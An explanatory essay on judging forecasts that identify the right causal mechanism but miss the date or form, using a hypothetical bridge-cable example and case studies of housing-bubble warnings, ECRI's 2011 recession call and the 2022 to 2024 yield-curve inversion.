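# Forecasts that get the mechanism right and the date or form wrong

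## Direction, timing and form

A mechanism-based forecast relies on a claim about what causes what, rather than on how often similar events have happened in the past. An economist who expects a recession because interest rates have risen is making one, as are many of the people who predict when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. These forecasts can be hard to grade when the cause turns out to be real but the event happens years earlier or later than predicted, takes a different form, or never happens. Whether the forecaster was right then depends on which part of the forecast is being graded.

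In an invented example, an engineer finds rust in a suspension bridge's main cable and predicts that the cable will snap at midspan within five years. It snaps in year twelve at the anchorage, the concrete block that ties the end of the cable to the ground.

Someone who knew nothing about rust could also have made a forecast for this bridge, by counting how often similar cables had snapped. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes evidence about the particular case from base-rate data, which show how similar cases turned out. When forecasting a new novel's sales, the plot and the author are evidence about the case, and the usual sales of novels are base-rate data. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If 30 of the 200 rusty cables on record snapped within five years of inspection, the base rate is 30 / 200 = 15%, and a base-rate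 forecaster would give a similar cable a 15% chance of snapping in that time.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people finish projects late because they rely far too heavily on the particular case. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take. But they also allowed that some questions have hardly any record, such as when medicine would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Even with a good record, a forecaster has to choose which past cases to count. The engineer's bridge belongs with all suspension bridges, with bridges on salt water, and with bridges whose wire came from the same mill, and each class may give a different rate. So forecasts based on mechanism tend to be made where there are few past cases to count, and there they are also hard to check.

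The contrast resembles the better-known one between the "inside view" and the "outside view". Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. Later writers have used both terms in several related senses, and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes proposals to drop them. "Mechanism-based" is narrower, because it excludes forecasts that rest only on a project plan or on extending past data without explaining what keeps the trend rising.

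### From a mechanism to a date

We can be certain that rust weakens steel without knowing when a steel structure will fail. The philosopher Karl Popper drew a general distinction between conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") and unconditional ones ("Y will take place"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientists derive unconditional predictions by combining conditional ones with a statement that the conditions hold.

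For the bridge, the engineer needs three numbers. Suppose that the cable has already lost 10% of its steel at midspan, that it loses another 4% of the original amount each year, and that it snaps once the loss reaches 30%. Then:

(30 − 10) / 4 = 5 years

Each of these numbers is an auxiliary assumption, a further premise that a forecaster needs to get a dated prediction from a mechanism. Each can be wrong while the others are right. If the rate is half what was assumed, or the threshold is 50%, the cable has ten years. If the inspector misread the gauge and the starting loss was only 2%, it has seven. The mechanism, rust weakening steel, is the same in all three cases.

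The engineer's date also depends on assumptions less visible than the numbers. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl listed several kinds of auxiliary assumption needed to derive an observation from a theory. They include further theory, beliefs about the instruments, the conditions of the experiment, and the clause that other things stay equal. The engineer relies on all of them: an account of how water reaches the inner wires, the gauge, the state of the cable at inspection, and nobody repairing the bridge or doubling its traffic. If a date needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Kahneman and Tversky made the same observation about construction schedules, where one strike or late delivery is enough to cause a delay. Their disturbances all make the date later, but the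 engineer's errors can go in either direction, since heavier traffic would make the break happen sooner.

It is easy to underestimate how far a single assumption can move a date. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives an example from electronics. Engineers test parts at high temperature because heat speeds up the reactions that destroy them, then multiply the time to failure by a factor to estimate the life in normal use. That factor depends on the activation energy, roughly the height of the barrier that the reaction has to cross. Between 125°C and 25°C, the factor is 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0, and both values are ordinary. A part that fails after 100 hours at 125°C would therefore last about a year and a half at 25°C with the first value and about 200 years with the second,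 even if the same kind of reaction destroys it in both cases.

If a cable still holds after the date it was forecast to break, at least one premise behind the forecast was false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that the failed prediction alone cannot show which one, because it came from all the premises together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the difficulty with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

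Duhem's point has limits in practice, because some premises cannot explain a failed forecast alone. The engineer's cable held at midspan for twelve years. If only the rate was wrong, the true rate averaged less than 20 / 12, or about 1.7% a year. If only the threshold was wrong, the cable can lose more than 58% of its steel and still hold, which an engineer would find hard to believe. The starting condition cannot explain the miss by itself, because even a cable with no rust would have reached the threshold in 30 / 4 = 7.5 years. An inspector can also narrow the possibilities by opening the cable and measuring.

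### Grading the bridge forecast

Direction is which way the mechanism pushes the outcome, here towards a weaker cable. Timing is the date or period the forecaster gives for the outcome. Form is where the outcome occurs, in what quantity, through which steps and to whom. A mechanism is vindicated when there is evidence that the stated cause produced the outcome, whether or not the date was right.

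Reliability engineers make a similar distinction between a failure mechanism and a failure mode. *Z94.16*, a glossary from the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers, defines a failure mechanism as the physical, chemical or other process that results in a failure. It defines a failure mode as the effect by which a failure is observed, such as a short circuit. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the example of a valve that does not open. Form is broader than failure mode because it also includes the size of the event and the people it affects.

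The table has two grades for the engineer. In the last column, a ship hits the bridge in year twelve, and the cable breaks at the same place on the same day.

| | The engineer's forecast | Rust breaks the cable | A ship breaks the cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The cable gets weaker | Right | Right |
| Timing | Within five years | Wrong by seven years | Wrong by seven years |
| Form | Snaps, at midspan | Snaps, but at the anchorage | Snaps, but at the anchorage |
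| Mechanism | Rust causes the break | Vindicated | Not vindicated |

A newspaper would report the same date and place in both cases. Only the broken wires distinguish them, so judging the mechanism requires evidence beyond the event itself.

Two of these grades are less firm than they look. A mechanism is easier to get right when it is stated loosely, and the engineer claimed only that rust would break the cable. If the engineer had predicted that rainwater would run down to the cable's lowest point, collect there and rust it through, the forecast would have been wrong about the mechanism, because damp air inside the anchorage caused the damage.

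The grade for form has a similar weakness. If inspectors had heard wires breaking in year four and the owner had closed the bridge before the cable broke, a grader could count this as the predicted failure in another form or as no failure at all. The physical facts don't settle which is right. NIST leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define what counts as a failure, which is best done before the test starts.

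### The ship and the hazard rate

The risks to the bridge from rust and from ships change differently over time, which a base rate doesn't show. The hazard rate is the probability that an event will happen in the next period if it hasn't happened yet. Of the 200 cables in the records, 170 were still whole after five years. If 17 of those snap in year six, the hazard rate for that year is 17 / 170 = 10%, which is the relevant figure for the owner of a bridge that is still standing. Dividing by the original 200 would give 8.5%, the chance at the time of inspection that a cable will break in year six.

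A hazard rate can rise, fall or stay level, according to *ETL 1110-2-560*, a US Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on reliability. The hazard from rust should rise, since each year leaves less steel. The hazard from ships should stay roughly flat, because the cable's age doesn't make a pilot more likely to lose control. NIST treats a component as broken when the first of its failure mechanisms runs its course, and adds the mechanisms' failure rates to get the total. If the hazard in year six is 10% from rust and 1% from ships, the bridge's total hazard that year is about 11%.

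Adding the rates assumes that the causes do not affect each other. On a real bridge they might, since a rusty cable could break under a blow that a sound one would have survived. In that case the last column of the table is too harsh, because rust did part of the damage. The test is whether the same ship would have broken an unrusted cable. If it would have, rust did not contribute to the break, however much of it the inspectors find.

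### Vague, lucky and conditional forecasts

A forecast that gets the mechanism right but the date wrong is easy to confuse with other things that superficially resemble it.

"That cable will fail one day" is a vague forecast. It fits almost any cable, and no amount of waiting can prove it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that the more a theory tells us about the world, the less probable it is and the more severely we can test it. The engineer who said the cable would fail within five years took that risk and was wrong. We learn something from that error that we could not have learned from the vague forecast. An engineer who quietly drops the five-year limit after it has passed has replaced a specific forecast with a vague one.

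A lucky forecast gets the outcome right, but the predicted mechanism doesn't cause it. If the ship instead hit the cable in year four and broke it at midspan, the direction, timing and form would all be right, and a grader who looked only at the calendar would give full marks. Yet rust would have played no part in the break (assuming, again, that a sound cable would also have broken). When NIST studies one failure mode, it has the analyst treat failures from other causes as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the process of interest had run its course. The collision therefore shows that rust had not broken the cable by then, but not whether it would have done so by year five.

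A conditional forecast neither succeeds nor misses if its condition never holds. Suppose the engineer had said, "If the owner does not dry out the cable, it will snap within five years," and the owner installed a dehumidifier that winter. The cable is still intact in year twelve, but it would also be intact if the engineer had been wrong about the rust. This reasoning applies only if the original forecast included the condition. Had the engineer said only "within five years", the owner's inaction would have been an auxiliary assumption that proved false, and the dated forecast would have missed, even if the engineer added the condition in year six.

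Popper doubted that unconditional long-range forecasts are possible outside systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system, and he thought human societies were not such systems. His objection is strong against anyone who claims to derive a certain date for a social event, but weaker against a forecaster who assigns a probability to each auxiliary assumption and gives a range of dates that reflects those probabilities. Bridges fall somewhere between eclipses and revolutions in how well they meet Popper's conditions, and the historical cases that follow cover a similar range.

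The US housing bubble illustrates the problem of timing, since house prices did fall, but years after some of the first warnings. When a recession forecast fails, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster was partly right, because the mechanism may have been at work even though no recession came. Ozone loss illustrates the problem of form. Chemists had identified the right family of chemicals, but the most severe loss appeared over Antarctica, in a place and season they had not predicted.

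## Timing: warnings of the US housing bubble

US house prices fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012, setting off the country's worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. In August 2002, Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, had predicted a collapse in *The Run-Up in Home Prices*. Prices then rose for almost four more years. Baker was right that prices would collapse but wrong about when, and people who acted on his warning too soon could have lost money.

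### Baker's argument in August 2002

Baker started by pointing out that home prices had risen by more than 47% since 1995, nearly 30% more than inflation. He contrasted this with the decades since the Second World War, when housing had shown no clear tendency to rise faster than other prices. Between 1951 and 1994, rents rose by 3.27% a year and consumer prices by 3.29%. In a 2009 interview, Baker told Leo W. Gerard that house prices had tracked inflation for the hundred years up to the 1990s.

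Baker considered whether incomes, demographics or supply could explain why people were paying more for houses. Median family income had grown by 2.3% a year between 1993 and 2000, but it had grown faster from 1947 to 1973 with only a modest effect on the relative price of housing. The baby boomers had pushed up demand when they set up households in the 1970s, but they were now approaching retirement. Supply was no tighter either, and Baker later told Gerard that builders were building houses at close to record rates.

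Low mortgage rates were the most popular explanation for the boom. Baker replied that buyers should care about the rate after inflation, which was 7.2 − 2.7 = 4.5% in 1993 and about 6.4 − 1.1 = 5.3% in mid-2002. By that measure, borrowing had become slightly more expensive. If buyers in 2002 expected inflation to return to 2.5%, their real rate was 3.9%, but the decline from 1993 still seemed too small to explain the boom.

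Baker's most direct evidence came from rents. A family that only wants somewhere to live can rent or buy, so a shortage of housing should raise the cost of both. After inflation, rents had risen by just under 10% since 1995 and house prices by 29%. The rental vacancy rate had reached 9.1%, the highest since records began in 1960. Baker concluded that people were paying more for houses because they expected to sell them for more. In such a bubble, the expectation of higher prices raises demand and therefore prices, which seems to confirm the expectation until buyers stop believing it.

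He then calculated that a collapse would lower prices by 11% if half the gap between prices and rents was a bubble, and by 22% if all of it was. Homeowners would lose between $1.3 trillion and $2.6 trillion. Using an estimate that households spend six cents less for every dollar of housing wealth they lose, he predicted that annual consumption would fall by $80 billion to $160 billion.

The danger to banks came from debt. On average, homeowners owned 55.2% of their home's value and owed the other 44.8%. If a $100,000 house lost 22% of its price, it would be worth $78,000, but the owner would still owe $44,800. That would leave the owner with $33,200, or 42.6% of the home's value. The average owner could bear that, but many had borrowed far more, and Baker expected them to owe more than their homes were worth and to default. In September 2002, in a passage he later quoted, he put the loss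 at over $2 trillion and said it would "jeopardize the survival of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac", two government-sponsored companies that owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages.

Baker was much vaguer about the date, writing that the process "must eventually come to an end". But he also thought that house prices would probably follow rents "in the months ahead", first slowing and then falling in real terms. Anyone who believed this would have expected the fall to begin within a year or two.

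### What house prices did

S&P's Case-Shiller index, the best-known national index of house prices, tracks the prices of the same houses each time they are resold. It peaked in July 2006 and fell 27.4% to its trough in February 2012, according to the table in Albany CEO's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller Index Reports Annual Gain In October 2025* (2026). The National Bureau of Economic Research dates the recession from December 2007 to June 2009.

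| Month | Index | Price in dollars (December 2002 = 100) | Price after inflation (December 2002 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | about 126 | 100 | 100 |
| July 2006 (peak) | 184.6 | 146 | about 130 |
| February 2012 (trough) | 134.0 | 106 | about 85 |
| August 2026 | 336.7 | 267 | about 145 |

The table starts four months after Baker's paper. Its first row is calculated by working back from the December 2012 index in FRED's *S&P Cotality Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index (CSUSHPINSA)*, using the yearly changes in Global Property Guide's *United States House Price Index / Monthly (National)*. The same yearly changes give the approximate inflation-adjusted figures for the peak and trough. The August 2026 index is from Equibles' copy of the FRED series. Its inflation-adjusted figure is rougher because it assumes consumer prices have risen by about 85% since December 2002.

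The national index never fell back to its late-2002 level in nominal terms. After inflation, it fell to about 15% below that level, within Baker's range of 11% to 22%. He had expected prices to fall after inflation and only "possibly in nominal terms", so the inflation-adjusted column is the fairer test. Prices fell further in big cities, where S&P's 20-city index was back at its late-2002 level in February 2012 even in nominal terms, as National Mortgage Professional reported in *Case-Shiller Indexes Down for the Sixth Consecutive Month*.

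Baker also got much of the form right. Owners defaulted, banks came under severe strain, and in September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But he got the timing wrong. House prices started to fall four years after his paper, and the recession began more than five years after it.

Baker's timing was better once he could see prices falling. In 2006 he published "Recession Looms for the U.S. Economy in 2007", a paper that Joseph Noel Walker's *Housing Bubble Week* lists among Baker's forecasts. The recession started in December 2007. Baker told Gerard that he had still been "somewhat premature", because he had expected the fall in prices to speed up sooner.

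### Whether a late warning is better

The economist Scott Sumner argued in The Money Illusion's *Bubble predictions* (2010) that Paul Krugman's 2005 call of a housing bubble was far better than Baker's, which readers of his blog had pointed out came three years earlier. To call something a bubble, he argued, is to predict that its price will fall back in the not too distant future. By his rough reading of a graph, real house prices in 2010 were about where they had been in 2002, so he graded Baker's 2002 forecast as neutral and his 2005 forecast as good.

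Sumner said that if real prices were lower in 2010 than in 2002, that would count as a win for Baker. On the Case-Shiller figures, they were about 3% lower at the end of 2009 and 8% lower at the end of 2010, but by the end of 2014 they had passed their 2002 level again. The 2005 warnings were much better timed. Someone who sold a typical house at the end of 2005 could have bought it back at the trough for 25% less, while someone who sold at the end of 2002 would have had to pay 6% more, after renting for nine years.

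Sumner is right about which warning was more useful to a seller, but that doesn't mean Baker understood the market better in 2005. One of Sumner's commenters noted that Baker said essentially the same thing in both years, with bigger numbers the second time. Baker described the same mechanism in both warnings, and his timing was better the second time mostly because the collapse was closer.

Being early can cost an investor much more than it costs a homeowner. Sumner's other example is the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who predicted a stock market crash in January 1987, when the Dow Jones index was around 1,700. The Dow rose to 2,700 in August and then crashed to 1,700 in October. Suppose an investor had believed Galbraith and sold short $17,000 worth of shares in January, which means borrowing the shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. By August, buying them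 back would have cost $27,000, a loss of $10,000. If the investor had put up $8,500 as security, the losses would have used it up when the Dow passed 2,550, and the broker would have closed the position before the crash. An investor rich enough to hold on until October would have roughly broken even, before fees. Someone who sold short $27,000 worth in August would have made $10,000 by October.

Andy Harless, another commenter, suggested limiting the losses from betting too early by repeatedly buying put options, which pay out if the price falls below a set level and otherwise cost only the fee. If the fee were 1% of the investor's original sum each month, ten months of protection in 1987 would have cost 10%. The investor could not lose everything in a few months, but if a bubble lasted another four years, the fees would total nearly half the original sum.

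Sumner considered the usual reply to his argument, that an early warning leaves time to act, and was unconvinced. He favoured tighter regulation of mortgage lending with or without a bubble, and he didn't want governments to act on bubble calls that might be wrong. In 2005, people had also said there were bubbles in Britain, New Zealand and Australia, but prices there had not collapsed by the time he wrote.

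But the figures support the reply more than Sumner allows. A family that bought an average house for $200,000 at the end of 2002 with a 10% deposit had a house worth about $212,000 at the trough. A family that paid the same price at the peak with a 20% deposit owed up to $160,000 on a house worth $145,000. Most of the harm therefore fell on people who bought after Baker's first warning, and stricter lending rules in 2003 could have protected many of them. Baker made this argument in a June 2004 statement that the Institute for Public Accuracy later reprinted. He put the bubble at nearly $4 trillion and said that delay only made the problem worse. The 2002 warning was the more useful of the two for regulators, who need years to change the rules.

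### Waiting for other people to sell

Investors who knew that houses were overpriced might still have preferred to wait before selling, for reasons Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, nobody observes the moment when an asset's price starts to exceed its value. Traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows how many others noticed first. No single trader can bring the price down. It collapses when enough of them have sold, or eventually for some outside reason if too few do.

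In a simple example, ten funds notice the overpricing one at a time, one each month, and the price collapses once six have sold. A fund that has just noticed might be the first, and could profit from several more months of rising prices, or it might be the tenth, and the others may be about to sell. If every fund sold as soon as it noticed, the collapse would come in month six. But each has a reason to hold on for a while as the price rises. If they all wait eight months, the sixth fund sells in month fourteen. By then, all ten have known for four months that the price is too high, yet it has kept rising.

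How long a fund should stay in an overpriced market depends on the chance of a collapse in the next year. If staying in for another year earns 5% when the price holds and loses 20% when it collapses, the fund breaks even on average when the chance of a collapse is 5 / (5 + 20) = 20%, and it should stay in if the chance is lower. The possible loss grows with the overpricing. If it reaches 30%, the fund should leave once the chance of a collapse passes about 14%.

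To predict the date, a forecaster would have to know what traders believe about one another, which examining the asset would not reveal. Abreu and Brunnermeier also showed that a public event can end a bubble even if it reveals nothing about the asset, because everyone sees it at the same time and can act on it together.

The model fits hedge funds better than it fits the housing market. Families can't easily sell houses short, and moving is expensive. Most buyers in 2005, like many economists, thought prices would keep rising, so they weren't waiting for the right moment to sell.

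### What economists thought in 2004 to 2006

Gerardi, Foote and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Boston, reviewed the research from those years in *Reasonable People Did Disagree* (2010) to see what a careful reader could have learned from it. They divided the researchers into pessimists, optimists and agnostics, and found that agnostics were the most common. The agnostics often had evidence that houses were overvalued but wouldn't predict that prices would fall.

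The optimists had a serious argument that high prices relative to rents did not prove there was a bubble. Charles Himmelberg, Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai wrote in 2005 that comparing prices with rents is misleading unless we also count what owning costs each year in interest, tax, maintenance and risk, less any expected rise in price. If owning costs 6% of the price each year, a rent of $12,000 justifies a price of $200,000. If the cost falls to 5%, the same rent justifies $240,000, a 20% rise without a bubble. People expect large gains in a bubble, which makes owning look cheap, so the three economists used each city's average gain over 25 years instead. They still found little sign of a bubble at the end of 2004.

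Other optimists relied on the historical record. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, denied in February 2004 that there was a bubble and pointed out that national house prices had not fallen since the Great Depression. This base-rate forecast was poor because in most of those decades prices had not risen so much relative to rents.

Krugman, one of the pessimists, argued in August 2005 that housing bubbles form on the coasts, where it is hard to build, and can't start in the flat middle of the country. His timing was good, but Gerardi and colleagues showed that the most bubble-like markets were Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land around them. They also wrote that early pessimists such as Baker had lost "a fair amount of credibility" by the time prices peaked.

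They concluded that the research available in 2006 could not settle the matter, and that optimism had been reasonable. They argue persuasively that a bubble is hard to prove from price ratios, but a regulator didn't need proof. They themselves advised that banks should be able to survive a 30% fall in house prices whether or not anyone predicts one. That advice would have been just as sound in 2002, and following it doesn't require knowing when prices will fall.

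A few people made money from the pessimists' reasoning. According to Gerardi and colleagues, the investors John Paulson and Paolo Pellegrini calculated that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend, and assumed that they eventually would. The three economists thought this reasoning deserved a zero in an undergraduate finance exam, because standard theory gives little reason to expect prices to return to a trend. Paulson and Pellegrini placed their bet in 2006, four years after Baker had used much the same reasoning. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell by about 35% from their peak, and the bet was hugely profitable.

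Bruce Bartlett, a former Treasury economist, had kept a file on the housing bubble since 2001. In *Who Saw The Housing Bubble Coming?* (2009), he recalled that many of the people in the file who had warned early lost credibility when no crash came, or decided that they had been mistaken and moved on to other subjects. He later thought that his own first column on the bubble, in December 2004, had given too much weight to reassurances from the Federal Reserve. He concluded that in economic forecasting, being right too soon is hardly different from being wrong.

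That fairly describes how people treated the forecasters. If forecasters stop warning as the years pass, the public hears fewer warnings just as the danger grows. Baker thought the incentives made this worse. He told Gerard that an economist who missed the bubble along with everyone else would keep his job, while one who warned of it risked ridicule or dismissal.

### Was there a bubble in 2002?

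Baker's mechanism has two parts. Buyers were paying more because they expected prices to keep rising, and nothing else justified what they paid.

There is good evidence, some of it from before the crash, that homebuyers expected prices to keep rising. Karl Case and Robert Shiller surveyed recent buyers in four areas in 2003, as Gerardi and colleagues recount. The average increase buyers expected over the next ten years ranged from 11.7% a year in Milwaukee to 15.7% a year in San Francisco, a rate that would more than quadruple a house's price in a decade. Some buyers may not have understood compound growth, as one critic suggested, but few who expected prices to stay level would have given such answers. Lenders behaved as if they shared the optimism. According to Baker, subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, nearly tripled as a share of the mortgage market between 2002 and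 2006.

The second part is harder to defend. Even at the trough, prices had lost only about four-fifths of their rise since 1995, after inflation. By August 2026 they were about a tenth above their 2006 peak after inflation, and well above the level that Baker had called a bubble. In *The 2000s Housing Cycle with 2020 Hindsight* (2021), Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Adam Guren and Timothy McQuade argued that lasting changes in housing supply and demand had started the boom, that buyers then became too optimistic, and that foreclosures pushed prices below their long-run level before the rebound.

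Baker hasn't accepted that the boom had sound causes. In *The Housing Bubble*, Baker and Merling (2016) argued that the bubble had been easy to recognise because rents had mostly kept up with inflation and vacancies had been close to record highs. High prices in 2026 weaken his assumption that house prices naturally return to the general rate of inflation, but they don't refute the argument on their own, since they may have causes that didn't exist in 2002.

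On this evidence, the mechanism was probably at work in 2006, when real house prices were 30% higher than at the end of 2002 and lending was much looser. It is still unclear whether houses were already overpriced when Baker first said they were. If they weren't, his 2002 forecast correctly described how a bubble would form and burst, rather than identifying one that already existed.

Baker has since warned of another bubble. In January 2026 he was moving his own investments away from what he considered an AI bubble, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *These prophets of economic doom are worried about another collapse*. The article notes that he had cut back on shares a couple of years before the dot-com crash of 2000 and sold his Washington flat about two years before local house prices fell. It also cites a study of financial crises since the Second World War, which found that when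 credit and asset prices grow rapidly in the same sector, the chance of a crisis starting within three years is about 40%. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 16% a year. This is high enough to worry a regulator, but an investor who bets on a crisis still has a 60% chance of not seeing one start within three years. The AI investment boom was still going in October 2026, and the article gives no date for the crash Baker expects, so his warning has neither come true nor failed.

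## When the predicted event does not come: recession calls

The collapse Baker predicted did come, so he could say he had been early. Forecasters often say the same before anything has happened, when it is hard to tell whether they are early or wrong. Predictions of US recessions can be checked against the official list kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body whose dates most economists accept. One recession on the list began in December 2007 and the next in February 2020. Between those dates, a well-regarded forecaster announced a recession that isn't on the list.

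### The recession of 2011, 2012 or 2013

The Economic Cycle Research Institute (ECRI) in New York sells forecasts of economic turning points. From 1949 to 1978, its co-founder Geoffrey Moore set the dates of US recessions for the NBER. ECRI follows leading indexes, which combine statistics that tend to turn before the whole economy does, such as share prices and new claims for unemployment benefit.

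ECRI warned its clients on 21 September 2011 and the public on 30 September. It said that the US economy was "tipping into a new recession" and that "there's nothing that policy makers can do to head it off", as quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *ECRI Recession Watch* (2014). When a television host asked when, Lakshman Achuthan, another of ECRI's co-founders, answered "Now", then said that the start would probably fall in the third or fourth quarter of 2011.

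That December, Achuthan widened the range of dates, telling Bloomberg Television that if no recession came in the last quarter of 2011 or the first half of 2012, "then we're wrong", though nobody would know for another year. The blogger New Deal democrat (2013) documents both interviews in *ECRI recession call*. Achuthan deserves credit for saying in advance what would prove him wrong, which few forecasters do.

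In July 2012 Achuthan said, "I think we're in a recession", and said his call had been for the first quarter of 2012 or, failing that, the middle of the year, according to Credit Writedowns' *Is ECRI changing its story on predicting a US recession?* (2012). The blog at first defended him against the charge of moving the date, but withdrew its defence in *Where Achuthan does explicitly say the recession would begin* after a reader sent in a video in which he gave a 2011 date.

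On 29 November 2012, with the year he had asked for almost up, ECRI announced that the recession had begun around July. Production, income and sales had all peaked that month, and only employment was still rising. ECRI had some reason to expect others to notice late. It explained in a March 2013 report, excerpted in Fabius Maximus' *Did the US fall into recession during 2012?* (2013), that in the previous six recessions the median delay before official figures first showed GDP shrinking had been half a year. In January 2013, about half a year after July, the first estimate for the last quarter of 2012 showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.1%. Government statisticians later revised that to growth of 0.1%.

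By early 2014, Achuthan was placing the recession's "epicenter" between October 2012 and March 2013. ECRI's *Documenting the Yo-Yo Years* (2014) argued that, years later, statisticians often revise down GDP for the periods around recessions, and that large revisions were still to come. Meanwhile, unemployment fell from 9.0% at the time of the call to 6.1% three years later. In 2015 ECRI wrote that the forecast "did turn out to be a false alarm". According to *ECRI Admits Incorrect Recession Call* (Calculated Risk, 2015), investors who sold their shares in September 2011 would by then have missed a rise of nearly 75%.

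### When the call became wrong

By a strict standard, the call failed at the end of 2011, when its first date passed. By Achuthan's own test, it failed a year later. Judging the call by either deadline ignores the possibility that ECRI had found a real process and misjudged its speed. But a forecaster who says an event is merely late, which psychologists call the off-on-timing defence, will always ask for more time.

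A better test is whether the process behind the forecast is still running. In 2005, three years after Baker's first warning, it was still running. Houses were more overpriced than before, and his reasons for expecting a fall had grown stronger. ECRI's call rested on a particular slowdown that its indexes had detected in 2011. By mid-June 2013, its weekly index was 7.5% higher than a year earlier. Whatever the indexes had detected was over, and any later recession would have needed new causes. By this test, ECRI's call had failed by the summer of 2013, about two years before ECRI said so.

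New Deal democrat asked ECRI that September to start a separate watch for the next recession, because a forecaster busy defending an old call could miss the next real downturn. That risk is a practical reason to retire a failed forecast. If the forecast stays open indefinitely, the next recession will also seem to confirm it, whatever causes that recession.

ECRI had been saying that the recession was late, but from November 2012 it said that the recession had already started and that the data did not show it clearly yet. This claim, which later data refuted, was bolder than "wait and see" because it could be tested against those data.

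One of Achuthan's interviewers, Tom Keene, said that amateurs look at the timing of a call and professionals at its "vector", or direction. ECRI can claim a little credit for direction, because GDP in the last quarter of 2012 was only 1.6% higher than a year earlier, and growth that slow had rarely occurred outside a recession. But ECRI had forecast that the economy would shrink, which is a far stronger claim than that growth would slow.

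### The inverted yield curve of 2022 to 2024

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today. Investors usually want a higher yield for lending to the government for ten years than for two. When short-term yields rise above long-term ones, the yield curve is inverted, and many economists expect a recession.

There are two main explanations of why one should follow. The first concerns what investors expect. Suppose that a two-year bond yields 5% and a ten-year bond 4%. An investor who expects yields to drop to 3.75% after two years would do equally well with either choice, ignoring compounding:

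(2 × 5 + 8 × 3.75) / 10 = 4%

Morningstar's *The Advisor’s Cheat Sheet to Recession Indicators* explains that investors tend to expect lower interest rates when they expect lower growth and inflation. On this account, a yield curve inversion reflects bond investors' forecasts and doesn't cause anything.

The second explanation is closer to a mechanism. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, raises short-term rates to fight inflation, often when the economy is overheating. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which GlobeSt quoted, wrote that most inversions happen this way. Expensive borrowing then slows spending and hiring. The inversion is a sign that the Fed is using high rates to slow the economy sharply, and those rates cause the recession.

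*The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), from the Canadian bank BMO, uses monthly averages to compare the latest inversion with earlier ones. The table gives its figures for two common versions of the curve.

| | Ten-year against two-year | Ten-year against three-month |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion began | July 2022 | November 2022 |
| Past recessions followed after | 11 to 23 months | 6 to 17 months |
| Average delay | 17 months | 12 months |
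| Start date from the average delay | December 2023 | November 2023 |
| Start date from the longest delay | June 2024 | April 2024 |

Some forecasters were more precise. In July 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within a year at 38%, using a model that combined Treasury yields with housing permits and consumer surveys, as Fortune (2022) reported. In October the model's figure reached 100%, according to BNN Bloomberg. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Bloomberg Forecast* (2022) also quotes a 73% chance within eleven months and a 25% chance within ten. Together, the three figures put three-quarters of the probability on a recession starting in September or October 2023. Little in economics justifies such precision, even when the forecaster has the mechanism right.

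No recession came. Employers added 339,000 jobs in May 2023, and real GDP grew by 3.0% in the year to the second quarter of 2024. BMO found that industrial production was 0.4% below its September 2022 peak and that employment in a household survey was down slightly since November 2023. But four of the six monthly measures that the NBER follows were still at their highs.

Other warning signs also failed. Ryan Boyle, an economist at Northern Trust, discussed them in *How were so many economists wrong on whether we’d have a recession?* (Clifford, 2024). GDP shrank for two consecutive quarters in early 2022, which meets a popular definition of a recession, but the NBER did not declare one, and a later revision showed growth in one of those quarters. The Sahm rule, which signals a recession when unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year, signaled one in July 2024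 but had stopped doing so by October.

The NBER has not dated a recession since. In January 2026, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* still gave April 2020 as the most recent trough. It dates recessions only in retrospect, so a very recent one could be missing, but there was little sign of one in November 2026. Unemployment was 4.1%, and none of the four gauges in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals across four measures* (2026) signaled a recession. GDP had grown at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). By November, 29 months had passed since the latest start date in the table, and the ten-year yield had been back above the two-year yield for more than two years, so this call is also over by the test that ended ECRI's.

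### A recession that arrived on time

The yield curve had also inverted from May to early October 2019. A recession began in February 2020, nine months after the inversion started. That was well within the usual delay for the three-month version, so the signal was correct if judged only by its timing.

But the pandemic caused the 2020 recession. Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib (2023) that the yield curve "just got lucky" and that he doubted a recession would have come that year without COVID. He is surely right that bond investors in May 2019 did not foresee a virus. The usual mechanism was also missing. This inversion came mostly from falling long-term yields, and the Boston Fed described monetary policy at the time as "unusually accommodative".

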